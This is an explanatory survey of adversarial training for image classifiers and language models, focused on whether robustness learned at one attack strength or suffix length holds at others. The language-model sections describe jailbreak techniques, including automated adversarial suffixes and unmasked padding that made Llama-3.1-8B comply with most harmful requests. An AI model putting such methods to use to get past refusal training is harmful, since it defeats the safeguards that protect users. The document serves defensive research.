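# How robustness learned at one attack strength carries over to stronger and weaker attacks

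## Attack strength, and what it means for robustness to transfer up or down

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to give the right output even when somebody has deliberately altered the input to make it fail. In an image classifier, which sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, the alteration is usually a slight change to the pixels. In a large language model, it is usually extra text, and the failure is an answer that the developers wanted the model to withhold. Developers in both fields make models more robust by attacking them during training, which requires choosing an attack strength. Attack strength, or perturbation magnitude, is how much an attacker may change or add, measured in units per pixel, tokens (the word fragments that language models read), or planted examples in a prompt. Real attackers may use a different strength, so a model may meet stronger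 attacks than it trained on, and also weaker ones, including no attack at all. Good results against stronger attacks do not guarantee good results against weaker ones, or vice versa.

### Attacks on images

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered the pixels of a photograph by no more than the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. This changed the answer given by GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. To explain them, Goodfellow and colleagues considered a model that multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, an attacker who moves every pixel by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, shifts the total by εmn. The shift grows with the number of pixels, so it can be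 large for a photograph even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

The attacker may choose any input within a fixed distance ε of the original, a set called a norm ball. Distance most often means the largest change to any one pixel (the ℓ∞ norm). Researchers then give ε in multiples of 1/255, which is one brightness level in an ordinary image file. Common choices are 4/255 and 8/255.

An attacker can find a damaging point in the ball using the gradient of the model's loss, which gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the model's error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient at each, and moves the image back into the ball whenever a step takes it outside.

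### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training means training on inputs that an attack has altered to make the current model fail, with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem, which for a norm ball reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

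Here x is an input, y its correct label, D the data distribution, θ the model's parameters and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ inside the ball that causes the largest loss. In the outer minimum, the developer looks for parameters that keep even that loss small. Because the formula includes the attack strength ε, the developer has to fix it before training.

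Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with FGSM or a few steps of PGD. Even FGSM, the faster of the two, helps. A digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues built erred on 89.4% of FGSM examples before adversarial training and 17.9% after. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses were tightly bunched, with no outliers. This is fair evidence that PGD comes close to the worst that gradient methods can find, though it cannot rule out a rare, far worse point. Training with FGSM alone risks catastrophic overfitting, in which the model ends up with almost no robustness to PGD, as in one run in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025).

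### Suffixes, refusals and success rates

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) write that OpenAI traditionally trained models to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the intent that the request suggests. They found this approach brittle when users hide their intent, and for GPT-5 they rewarded safe and helpful output instead.

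An attacker can also leave the request unchanged and append an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens found by automated search to make the model comply. Much later work builds on the method set out in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, use such suffixes in training. For each harmful request, they search for a suffix of m tokens that makes a harmful answer as probable as possible, then train the model to refuse the request with the suffix attached. This resembles the min-max problem, with m in place of ε, but the two steps don't share a single loss, because the search raises the probability of one particular harmful answer while the training raises the probability of a refusal. They also add a second term to the training loss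 that rewards good answers to ordinary instructions. Without it, a model that refused everything would score perfectly, even though refusing harmless requests, or over-refusal, is also a failure.

For classifiers, the usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the bound. For language models, it is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack obtains the unwanted output. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out how much this rate depends on the judge of success (a person, a text-matching rule or another model) and on how many tries the attacker gets. An attack that works 5% of the time on a single try works at least once in 50 independent tries about 92% of the time. Comparing success rates across suffix lengths therefore requires the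 same requests, judge and number of tries at each length. Otherwise, the difference may have nothing to do with length.

### Keeping robustness and matching the specialist

Upward transfer means that robustness learned at one magnitude holds at larger ones, and downward transfer means that it holds at smaller ones, including zero. For a refusal-trained model, zero means a harmful request with no suffix, and catching over-refusal requires a separate test on harmless requests. A transfer grid has training magnitude on one axis, test magnitude on the other and a score in each cell. The diagonal cells show the scores of specialists, which are models tested at the same magnitude they were trained at.

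Readers of such a grid can ask whether a model keeps its robustness, which means following that model's own scores from one test magnitude to another. They can also ask whether the model matches the specialist, which means comparing it with a different model at the same test magnitude. It is easy to run these together. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, measured grids for image classifiers, found that the specialist nearly always wins at its own magnitude, and concluded that robustness learned at one magnitude generalizes poorly to others. Going down, that is a finding about matching the specialist. It cannot mean that a model's own robust accuracy falls as the attack weakens, because for norm balls a short proof excludes that:

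If ε₁ ≤ ε₂, every perturbation of size at most ε₁ is also a perturbation of size at most ε₂.

If a fixed model classifies an image correctly under every perturbation up to ε₂, it also does so under every perturbation up to the smaller ε₁. The model's robust accuracy at ε₁ is therefore at least as high as at ε₂.

An image's margin is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify it, or zero if the model misclassifies it without any perturbation. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of images with a margin greater than ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) define their robustness–perturbation curve this way in *Adversarial Frontiers*. This curve can only stay level or fall as ε grows.

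The proof concerns true robust accuracy, which experimenters rarely know. Checking every point in the ball is computationally intractable in general, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains, so experimenters run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. Because an attack can miss a perturbation that exists, this count is an upper bound on the true number. Certified methods, which prove that no perturbation in the ball works, give lower bounds, but these can be far too pessimistic, according to *RobustBench* (2020). Measured accuracy can therefore rise with ε. When it does so on the same images, the attack at the larger ε has missed a perturbation that works, because the larger ball contains every perturbation found at the smaller ε. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends checking that attacks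 succeed more often with a larger perturbation budget, and that accuracy falls to the level of guessing when the budget is very large.

### Ten images

Nesting compares a model with itself and has no bearing on how some other model would do. An invented example makes the gap plain. Two classifiers face the same ten images. Model A, which its developers trained at ε = 2, has a margin of 3 on eight images, 1 on the ninth and 0 on the tenth. Model B, which they trained at ε = 6, has a margin of 8 on six images and 0 on the other four. Counting the margins greater than ε gives the grid:

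| | Test at ε = 0 | Test at ε = 2 | Test at ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (trained at 2) | 9/10 | 8/10 | 0/10 |
| Model B (trained at 6) | 6/10 | 6/10 | 6/10 |

Model B scores the same at ε = 6 and at every weaker attack strength, so its downward transfer is perfect in the sense that it keeps all its robustness. However, it classifies two fewer images correctly than model A at ε = 2 and three fewer with no attack. Model A is the better choice against weak attacks, but none of its robustness transfers up to ε = 6.

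The two curves cross at ε = 3, so a test at a single magnitude can make either model look better. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) object to testing only at zero and at one target because this misses what happens in between. They propose expected robustness, the accuracy averaged over all magnitudes from zero to the target. With all magnitudes weighted equally, model A averages 85% from 0 to 2 and model B averages 60%. From 0 to 6, model A's average drops to about 42%, while model B's stays at 60%. The average is more informative than accuracy at a single magnitude, but it still depends on the chosen upper limit.

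The ranking of real models also changes with attack strength. When Scionis and colleagues moved ε away from the value that the RobustBench leaderboard uses, 17 defences for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, shifted by at least five ranks under one common norm. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) had already recommended comparing whole curves because rankings can change in this way.

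Sometimes no model can match both A's score at ε = 2 and B's at ε = 6, so B's lower score at ε = 2 need not mean that it was badly trained. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for an artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time, and a large number d of faint features. Each faint feature is random noise of variance 1 around a mean of η times the label, where η is about 3/√d. Averaging the faint features reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√d, so the average is centred about three standard deviations on the correct side of zero and gives the right class more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can move every feature by 2η can shift that centre from η to −η times the label, and the average then gives the wrong class more than 99% of the time. The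 strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift this small cannot change its sign.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore scores 95% with or without the attack. Like model B, it loses no accuracy as the attack weakens, but at zero strength another classifier beats it, here the one that averages the faint features. No classifier can do best both with and without the attack. If the strong feature is right with probability p, a classifier that errs on a share e of unaltered inputs has a robust accuracy of at most e·p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs caps robust accuracy at 19%. This is because an attacked input whose strong feature is right looks exactly like an unattacked input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong, so a classifier that gets the unattacked one right must get the attacked one wrong. More data does not remove this limit, because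 it comes from the task itself. How closely photographs resemble this task has to be measured.

### Why suffix lengths do not nest

For text attacks, it is an open question whether robustness carries over even to weaker attacks, because the nesting proof may not apply. Fu and colleagues define their attack as a search over suffixes of exactly m tokens, so the set of 5-token suffixes and the set of 50-token suffixes have no members in common. A model could in principle refuse under every 50-token suffix and comply under some 5-token one.

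Repairing the proof would require a way to extend each successful short suffix into a successful long one by adding 45 tokens that do not spoil the attack. Fu and colleagues suggest viewing each adversarial token as a replacement for a padding token, one of the blanks that software inserts to make the texts in a batch equal in length. Padding is neutral only when the software masks it, that is, excludes it from the model's computation, and an attacker who can only send text cannot control the mask. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, placed unmasked padding in front of prompts to ten open models. One of these, Llama-3.1-8B, mostly continued to refuse harmful requests with fewer than 32 padding tokens but complied with 77.5% of them at 128.

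Ordinary filler also has effects, which vary. In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025), long runs of repeated punctuation improved the reasoning of language models. In *SmoothLLM* (2023), inserting 10% more characters at random into a working adversarial suffix cut its success rate to below 1%. An attacker who searches for filler instead of inserting it at random may well find some that leaves the suffix working. The long suffixes may therefore include an equivalent of every short one, but that would be an empirical fact about a given model, not a consequence of the definitions.

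Researchers can avoid the difficulty by defining the attack differently. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, allow suffixes of any length up to a maximum, so the sets nest as norm balls do. Their defence, erase-and-check, relies on this definition. It deletes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time, up to d of them, passes the original and each shortened version to a safety filter, and labels the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker added d tokens or fewer, one of the versions checked is the bare request, so a filter that catches the bare request catches it under every such suffix. With a limit of 20 tokens and Llama 2 as the filter, the guarantee covered 92% of harmful prompts at every suffix length up to that limit, and the procedure labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly. Refusal training comes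 with no such guarantee. Fu and colleagues held the suffix length fixed within each run, at values from 5 to 50 tokens in training and from 5 to 120 in testing, so their definition of the attack does not determine the order of the scores along a row of that grid.

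## The view that training at the largest perturbation covers the smaller ones

Because each norm ball contains the smaller ones, a simple rule for training an image classifier is to use the strongest plausible attack and expect the model to withstand weaker ones too. In *CAT*, a paper on customized adversarial training, Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020) write that developers should always use a large ε if adversarial training can always bring the robust error close to zero. They argue that in practice it can't.

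### What inclusion guarantees

Write A_t(s) for the robust accuracy, at test strength s, of a model trained at strength t. For any s between zero and t, nesting gives

$$A_t(t)\;\le\;A_t(s)\;\le\;A_t(0)$$

A model trained at strength t scores at least as well against weaker attacks as it does at t, and no higher than its clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on unaltered images. A developer who trains at t instead of a weaker strength s therefore loses at most the difference between the score at s of a model trained at s and the chosen model's score at t. There is no similar lower bound for attacks stronger than t, and accuracy could in principle drop to zero just above it.

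The floor is only useful if it is high. Tsipras and colleagues trained models at several strengths on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On MNIST, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, their model trained at ε = 0.3 scored 89.9% at that strength and 97.4% on unaltered digits. Its score at 0.1 must lie between those two figures. The specialist for 0.1 scored 95.1%, so training at three times the strength costs at most about five points there. On CIFAR-10, the model trained at 8/255 scored 41.9% at 8/255 and 79.6% on unaltered images, while the specialist for 2/255 scored 69.9% at 2/255. The stronger training could leave a developer 28 points worse off at 2/255 or almost 10 points better off, and only a test at 2/255 can tell which. (With measured scores these limits are approximate.)

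### The Fashion-MNIST grid

A small recent grid in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) gives the rule some of its best support. Durgule used Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of clothing in ten classes, all greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels. The small network had two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and a final layer that produces class scores. Durgule trained one model on unaltered images, one at ε = 0.1 and one at ε = 0.2. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so an attacker at ε = 0.2 could change each pixel by up to a fifth of the full range.

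Both adversarial models trained on images altered by a 20-step PGD attack with a step size of ε/4. The loss gave equal weight to altered and unaltered images. Durgule ran the same attack on each test image from three random starting points and counted the image as correct only if all three attempts failed.

| | Unaltered images | Test at ε = 0.1 | Test at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on unaltered images | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
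| Trained at ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Trained at ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The model trained at 0.1 loses nearly all its robustness when the attack strength doubles to 0.2, remaining robust on only 835 of the 10,000 images. The model trained at 0.2 necessarily scores higher at 0.1 than at 0.2. At 0.1, it also scores 2.3 points higher than the model trained at that strength, but it scores 1.6 points lower on unaltered images.

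Durgule's conclusion that robustness does not transfer across perturbation budgets fits the model trained at 0.1 but not the one trained at 0.2, which stays robust at the weaker strength and outperforms the specialist there. This result is also an exception to Hou and Liu's finding that the specialist nearly always performs best.

Durgule mainly studied whether the course of a PGD attack reveals how robust a model is, recording attacks at ε = 0.1 on 3,000 correctly classified images per model. At the last step, the average losses of the two adversarially trained models were close (0.388 and 0.440), although their accuracies at ε = 0.2 differ by 60 points. A developer who looked only at the average loss at ε = 0.1 would have had little warning of one model's collapse at ε = 0.2.

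The 2.3-point lead over the specialist is less certain than the collapse. The choice of 10,000 test images would not normally produce a lead that large by chance, but runs of the same training method can also differ. Durgule repeated the experiments with three random seeds, but the grid gives only one score per cell, with no spread. The specialist may also be weak because of how it was trained. Durgule kept the version of each model that did best on unaltered validation images, which may not be the most robust version. Giving half of the loss to unaltered images can also reduce robustness. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on such a mixture for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 79.6% to 84.7%, but robust accuracy fell from 41.9% to 37.6%. A larger ε for the altered half may simply offset such a loss.

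Durgule acknowledges that the study covers one dataset and one compact network and did not use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that often finds failures PGD misses. The gap is 65 points, so these limitations are unlikely to change the finding that the model trained at 0.1 fails at 0.2.

### Nearby strengths on CIFAR-10

Older results on CIFAR-10 use colour photographs and larger networks. Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization*, varied the training strength and the test strength one at a time. They used an 18-layer network and their own version of adversarial training, which adjusts the model before each attack so that its class scores for attacked images are less sharply separated. These are the scores of the best version saved during training:

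| | Test at 4/255 | Test at 8/255 | Test at 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 4/255 | not reported | 45.5% | not reported |
| Trained at 8/255 | 70.1% | 52.2% | 34.9% |
| Trained at 12/255 | not reported | 53.3% | not reported |

Against attacks at 8/255, the model trained at 12/255 scores 1.1 points higher than the specialist trained at 8/255, while the model trained at 4/255 scores 6.7 points lower. The 1.1-point lead grows to 2.4 points for the final versions of the models, whose robustness to attacks on test images had declined late in training. These scores are for 20-step PGD, and the choice of attack matters because AutoAttack lowered the specialist's score from 52.2% to 48.2%. Zhang and colleagues report no AutoAttack score for the model trained at 12/255. They also don't report how the model trained at 8/255 compares with a specialist at 4/255, which is the comparison most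 relevant to the rule.

In this table, robustness carries over only partly to stronger attacks. The model trained at 8/255 keeps about two thirds of its robust accuracy when the attack is 1.5 times as strong. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) reports a similar result for a kind of attack that is easier to resist, in which a single perturbation has to work on many images. Fine-tuning at 10/255 reduced the success rate of these attacks at 15/255 from 91.3% to 11.5%. At 5/255, the attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time after fine-tuning.

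Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, tried much smaller increases in the training perturbation and tested them with stronger attacks. They trained a 28-layer network for CIFAR-10 at 8, 8.8 and 9.6/255, then tested every model at 8/255 with AutoAttack's main gradient methods and a further attack that aims at each wrong class in turn. Robust accuracy rose from 50.8% to 51.7% and then 51.8%. This one-point gain is about four times the standard deviation across ten runs at 8/255, so it is probably real. With 500,000 extra training images, robust accuracy rose only from 58.4% to 58.8%, a gain much closer to the variation between runs. Clean accuracy fell from 90.9% to 89.4%.

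Gowal and colleagues regard the training radius, ε, as a way to shift the balance between clean and robust accuracy. The training method TRADES controls that balance directly by penalising differences between a model's outputs on altered and unaltered images. It reached 51.9% robust accuracy at 8/255 without a larger ε, and increasing ε did not improve it similarly. This suggests that some of the benefit of a larger ε comes from correcting a training method that favours clean accuracy too much. A developer could make the same correction in other ways.

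One earlier comparison on CIFAR-10 goes against the rule. In *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019) used two ordinary adversarially trained models as baselines, one trained at 8/255 and one at 12/255. Each did better than the other at test strengths close to its own training strength. The paper graphs this result without giving the scores, so the size of the difference is hard to judge. The result conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' finding about which model is better near 8/255, but the two studies also used different networks and training methods.

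### When ε is larger than the distance between classes

The main objection to the rule is that a uniformly large ε is too large for some images. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with artificial points in two classes that a straight line can separate with a margin of 1.75 on each side. Adversarial training gave a nearly ideal boundary at ε = 1 but a much worse one at ε = 4, because no line can keep all the points on the correct side when each can move by 4.

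An even simpler case, invented here, shows why the damage extends to weak attacks. Three points of class A lie at −1.75 on a number line, and two points of class B lie at +1.75. A classifier chooses a boundary and labels everything to its left A. At ε = 1, a boundary at zero classifies all five points correctly under every perturbation. At ε = 4, an attacker can push the A points as far as 2.25 and the B points as far as −2.25, so a boundary at zero fails on all five. A boundary at 3 still classifies the three A points correctly but gets both B points wrong, for a robust accuracy of 60%, which is the best possible at ε = 4. Training at ε = 4 therefore favours the boundary at 3. As inclusion guarantees, the resulting classifier does at least as well against weaker attacks as it does at ε = 4, but it still scores only 60% at ε = 1 and with no attack, while the boundary at zero scores 100% in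 both cases.

In real image sets, some images lie closer than others to another class. Cheng and colleagues argue that a large uniform ε sacrifices these images and distorts the boundary for the rest. They propose giving each image its own ε, which is one of several ways to train at more than one strength.

At a still larger ε, the attacker can change what the picture shows. The training formula keeps the original label for every image in the ball. If an attacker can alter a photograph of a cat until it really looks like a dog, the label is still "cat", and the model learns something false. Tsipras and colleagues used large perturbations to produce visible changes in images, with bounds of 0.125 (about 32/255) on CIFAR-10 and 0.25 on a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They write that perturbations of this size could change an image's true class, which would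 make training against them impossible. However, they also include 0.3 on MNIST among these large bounds, and they successfully trained a model at that strength, so the limit depends on the dataset.

For any dataset with pixel values from 0 to 1, the task is certainly impossible by ε = 0.5. No pixel value is more than 0.5 from the middle of the range, so an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The model must give that grey image a single label, which can be correct for only one class. With ten equally common classes, robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed 10%. A model that always predicts the same class reaches this limit, and also scores 10% at every weaker strength.

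### A good fit in training and a worse result in testing

Large neural networks can often fit their training images even at a demanding ε, which might seem to answer the objection about margins. Cheng and colleagues argue that a cost remains, because robustness on training images carries over less well to new ones. They trained VGG-16, a 16-layer network, on CIFAR-10 at three strengths and measured robust accuracy at the smallest, 0.01, or about 2.5/255:

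| Training ε | Robust accuracy on training images | Robust accuracy on test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.96% | 69.79% | 30.2 points |
| 0.02 | 99.99% | 69.06% | 30.9 points |
| 0.03 | 99.16% | 66.04% | 33.1 points |

The paper's text gives the largest training strength as 0.3, but the table has 0.03. All three models are almost perfect on the training images, so the condition for the rule holds there. On test images, doubling the training strength lowers accuracy by 0.7 points and tripling it lowers accuracy by 3.75. Only 0.8 of the 3.75 points come from a worse fit to the training images, and the rest from a wider gap between training and test accuracy.

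The table supports the objection but also shows that the drop from doubling ε can be small. The table doesn't give the spread between runs, so a difference of 0.7 points could be due to chance. The larger drop at 0.03 is better evidence, although it comes from one network on one dataset.

Cheng and colleagues offer two theoretical reasons for the wider gap. They cite an earlier result that a measure of how flexibly a family of models can fit data has a lower bound that depends on ε. They also derive an upper limit on the error of a model that fits its training data perfectly, which grows with the average of one divided by each image's margin. Their margin combines changes to the input with changes to the output. A few images with tiny margins can dominate this average. If 99 images have a margin of 4 and one has a margin of 0.01, the average is about 1.25, compared with 1 if every image had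 a margin of 1. Widening most margins therefore does not lower the limit if a few images end up very close to the boundary.

The limit also contains a factor for the complexity of the network, which Cheng and colleagues estimated from the size of its weights. The model trained at 0.03 had the lowest estimate but did worst on test images. Complexity measured this way cannot explain the wider gap, so the small margins are the more plausible explanation.

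### Clean accuracy as a ceiling

Newer experiments show how much clean accuracy a large training ε can cost. *SORA* (2026) includes results for N-FGSM, a method that trains on one-step attacks, on CIFAR-10 at four strengths. Accuracy under attack comes from ten-step PGD at each model's own training strength:

| Training ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 87.4% | 66.4% |
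| 8/255 | 79.1% | 48.7% |
| 12/255 | 69.4% | 37.5% |
| 16/255 | 61.2% | 29.2% |

The model trained at 16/255 classifies 61.2% of unaltered images correctly, so its accuracy can't exceed 61.2% under any attack. The model trained at 4/255 scores 66.4% under attack at 4/255, so we know without testing the 16/255 model that it does at least five points worse at that strength. This comparison doesn't always settle the question. For the training method that *SORA* introduces, the corresponding figures are 67.7% and 66.9%, so the model trained at 16/255 could still do better at 4/255, but by less than a point.

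The loss of clean accuracy from training at a larger perturbation depends on the images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), models trained at 8/255 had consistently but only slightly lower clean accuracy than models trained at 4/255.

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, ran AutoAttack at four strengths on models trained at 8/255, and repeated each experiment five times. On CIFAR-10, a 34-layer network with ordinary adversarial training scored 45.5% at 8/255, 66.3% at 4/255, 76.0% at 2/255 and 80.1% at 1/255. The same network without adversarial training scored 37.5% at 1/255. Training at 8/255 thus gave substantial protection at every weaker strength, although there were no models trained at those strengths for comparison.

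On photographs of 200 bird species, where the differences between classes are much finer, the same training strength did far worse. Ordinary adversarial training brought the clean accuracy of a 50-layer network down from 73.7% to 34.6%. Redgrave and Czajka compared it with a method of their own that weakens the training attacker by leaving the most important pixels unchanged. The version that chose those pixels automatically gave the following results:

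| Training attacker | Unaltered images | Test at 1/255 | Test at 4/255 | Test at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May alter every pixel | 34.6% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 4.6% |
| Must leave important pixels unchanged | 57.2% | 44.0% | 13.7% | 1.6% |

Both models had the same training ε, so this is only indirect evidence about the choice of ε. Still, the restricted attacker is weaker, and training against it gained 16 points at 1/255 but lost three at 8/255. This pattern is common in their results, but with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, training against the restricted attacker gave better results at every attack strength.

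Redgrave and Czajka also asked 330 people whether bird photographs had been altered. Participants recognised more than 80% of the images altered at 8/255, but almost always missed the changes at 1/255. When a person may look at the images, it could therefore be a mistake to give up accuracy against weak attacks for robustness at 8/255, because people are unlikely to notice the weak attacks.

### When the larger ε beats the specialist

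The comparisons with usable scores can be set side by side. Each row takes a test strength and subtracts the specialist's robust accuracy from that of a model trained at a larger ε:

| Source and data | Test ε | Larger training ε | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 9.6/255 (1.2 times) | +1.0 |
| Gowal and colleagues, CIFAR-10 with extra images | 8/255 | 9.6/255 (1.2 times) | +0.4 |
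| Zhang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 12/255 (1.5 times) | +1.1 |
| Durgule, Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 (2 times) | +2.3 |
| Cheng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 0.02 (2 times) | −0.7 |
| Cheng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 0.03 (3 times) | −3.8 |
| N-FGSM in *SORA*, CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 16/255 (4 times) | −5.2 or lower |

The networks, training methods and attacks differ from row to row, so the table cannot give a precise threshold. On CIFAR-10, modest increases in ε tend to help slightly and large ones hurt. The ratio alone does not determine the outcome, because doubling ε helped on Fashion-MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. Fashion-MNIST, the simpler dataset, also tolerates a larger absolute ε. The model trained on it at 0.2, or 51/255, still scored 68% at that strength, while the CIFAR-10 models trained with N-FGSM had fallen to 29% by 16/255.

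Two opposing effects could produce this pattern. A model's margins are usually smaller on test images than on the images it trained on, so training for a wider margin than needed leaves room for that shrinkage. This would explain why a small increase in ε helps, and why it helped less when Gowal and colleagues added more training images. But as ε grows, more images lie too close to another class for the model to protect them, and the gap between training and test results widens. Nobody has separated these effects in a single experiment, so the explanation is still a conjecture.

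On unaltered images, the model trained at the larger ε is usually less accurate. The main exception is when training data are scarce. Tsipras and colleagues found that with little data, adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, because the altered images acted as additional training examples. The benefit shrank as they added data, and with the full training sets, clean accuracy generally declined as the training attack grew stronger.

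## The view that training on short adversarial suffixes protects against long ones

Fu and colleagues argue that training a language model on short adversarial suffixes protects it against much longer ones. This is almost the reverse of the argument for training image models on strong attacks, which is that a large perturbation includes the smaller ones. Fu and colleagues conclude that training at a length of order √M is enough to defend against suffixes of length M. "Of order" allows for a factor that doesn't depend on M. If that factor is one, a developer worried about 100-token suffixes would train on 10-token ones.

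This approach is appealing mainly because searching for long suffixes takes a lot of GPU memory and time, though earlier work had found that longer adversarial prompts are more effective, which suggests training on long ones. The evidence that training on short suffixes protects against long ones consists of a theorem about a much simpler model and experiments on real chat models.

### A regression problem in place of a prompt

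In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. The theorem concerns a simple version. Each prompt contains N examples, and each example pairs an input x with a label y = w·x. The input is a list of d random numbers with covariance matrix Λ. The vector w is the task, drawn anew for each prompt. The prompt ends with a query x_q, and the model must predict w·x_q.

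The model is a single layer of linear self-attention. Self-attention is the mechanism by which a transformer, the usual design for language models, combines information from different parts of its input. The linear version omits a nonlinear step. After the training described below, its prediction takes the form

$$\hat y=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,x_i^{\top}A\,x_q$$

where A is a matrix that the model learns. If Λ is the identity matrix I, the average of y_i·x_i approaches w as the number of examples grows, so A = I gives almost the right answer.

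The attacker appends M more examples. Their labels are correct for the original inputs, but the attacker then moves each input by a vector of length at most ε to make the squared error on the query as large as possible. The model now averages over N + M examples. M stands for the length of the suffix, and ε stands for the limited vocabulary from which each token must come.

Fu and colleagues consider this a fair stand-in for a suffix attack because in both cases the attacker manipulates the end of the prompt and the developer trains on the result. But the two differ in ways that matter for length. The order of the examples doesn't affect an average, so the "suffix" could be anywhere in the prompt, whereas a language model is sensitive to position. An attacker with more examples than necessary can also leave some unchanged, which adds only correct examples. Longer attacks therefore come close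 to including the shorter ones, but nobody has shown the same for suffixes made of tokens.

### Why training at one length protects at others

The attacker's moves enter the prediction error in several products at once, which makes the min-max problem hard to solve. Fu and colleagues therefore minimise an upper bound on the loss, called a surrogate. They split the error into four parts, one without the attacker's moves and three with them. The square of a sum of four numbers is at most four times the sum of their squares, and each squared part has a formula or a simple upper limit. They then prove that gradient descent with infinitely small steps, from a suitably small starting point, reaches the minimum of the surrogate. There the learned matrix is

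$$A=\big(\Gamma(M_{\text{train}})\,\Lambda+\varepsilon^{2}\psi(M_{\text{train}})\,I\big)^{-1}\Lambda$$

with

$$\Gamma(M)=\frac{N+M+1}{N+M}\,\Lambda+\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)}{N+M}\,I,\qquad \psi(M)=\frac{M^{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)}{(N+M)^{2}}$$

where Tr(Λ) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Λ.

The formula is easier to read when Λ = I. The matrix A is then a single number a times the identity, and

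$$a=\frac{1}{g(M_{\text{train}})},\qquad g(M)=1+\frac{d+1}{N+M}+\varepsilon^{2}d\left(\frac{M}{N+M}\right)^{2}$$

With many examples and no attack, *a* is close to 1. The last term of *g* depends on the share of examples that the attacker controls. Increasing this share in training makes *a* smaller.

A smaller a limits the attacker directly. The worst move for each suffix example is straight along the direction of the query, forwards or backwards depending on the sign of its label. Adding up these moves, the attacker can shift the prediction by at most

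$$\frac{a\,\varepsilon\,\|x_q\|}{N+M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}|y_i|$$

where the sum runs over the suffix examples. Halving a halves this shift, whether the suffix has five examples or 500. The training length determines how far the weights shrink, but the shrinkage then protects at every test length, longer or shorter.

In this simple setting, a model becomes robust by responding less to the prompt, which also shrinks the useful part of its prediction. With a = 0.26, its prediction averages about a quarter of the correct value even without an attack.

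### Where the square root comes from

The main theorem limits the error of a model trained at one length and attacked at another:

$$\mathcal R(M_{\text{train}},M_{\text{test}})\;\le\;2\,\mathrm{Tr}\Big[\Lambda^{3}\big(\Gamma_{\text{test}}\Lambda+\varepsilon^{2}\psi_{\text{test}}I\big)\big(\Gamma_{\text{train}}\Lambda+\varepsilon^{2}\psi_{\text{train}}I\big)^{-2}+\Lambda\Big]$$

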